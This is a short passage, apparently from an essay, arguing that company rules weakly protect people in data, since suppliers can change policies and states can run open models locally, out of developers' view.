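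Company rules are weak protection for the people in the data. A supplier can change its policy or grant a customer an exception. A state can also download an open model and run it on its own computers, where the developer cannot see what the state is searching for.
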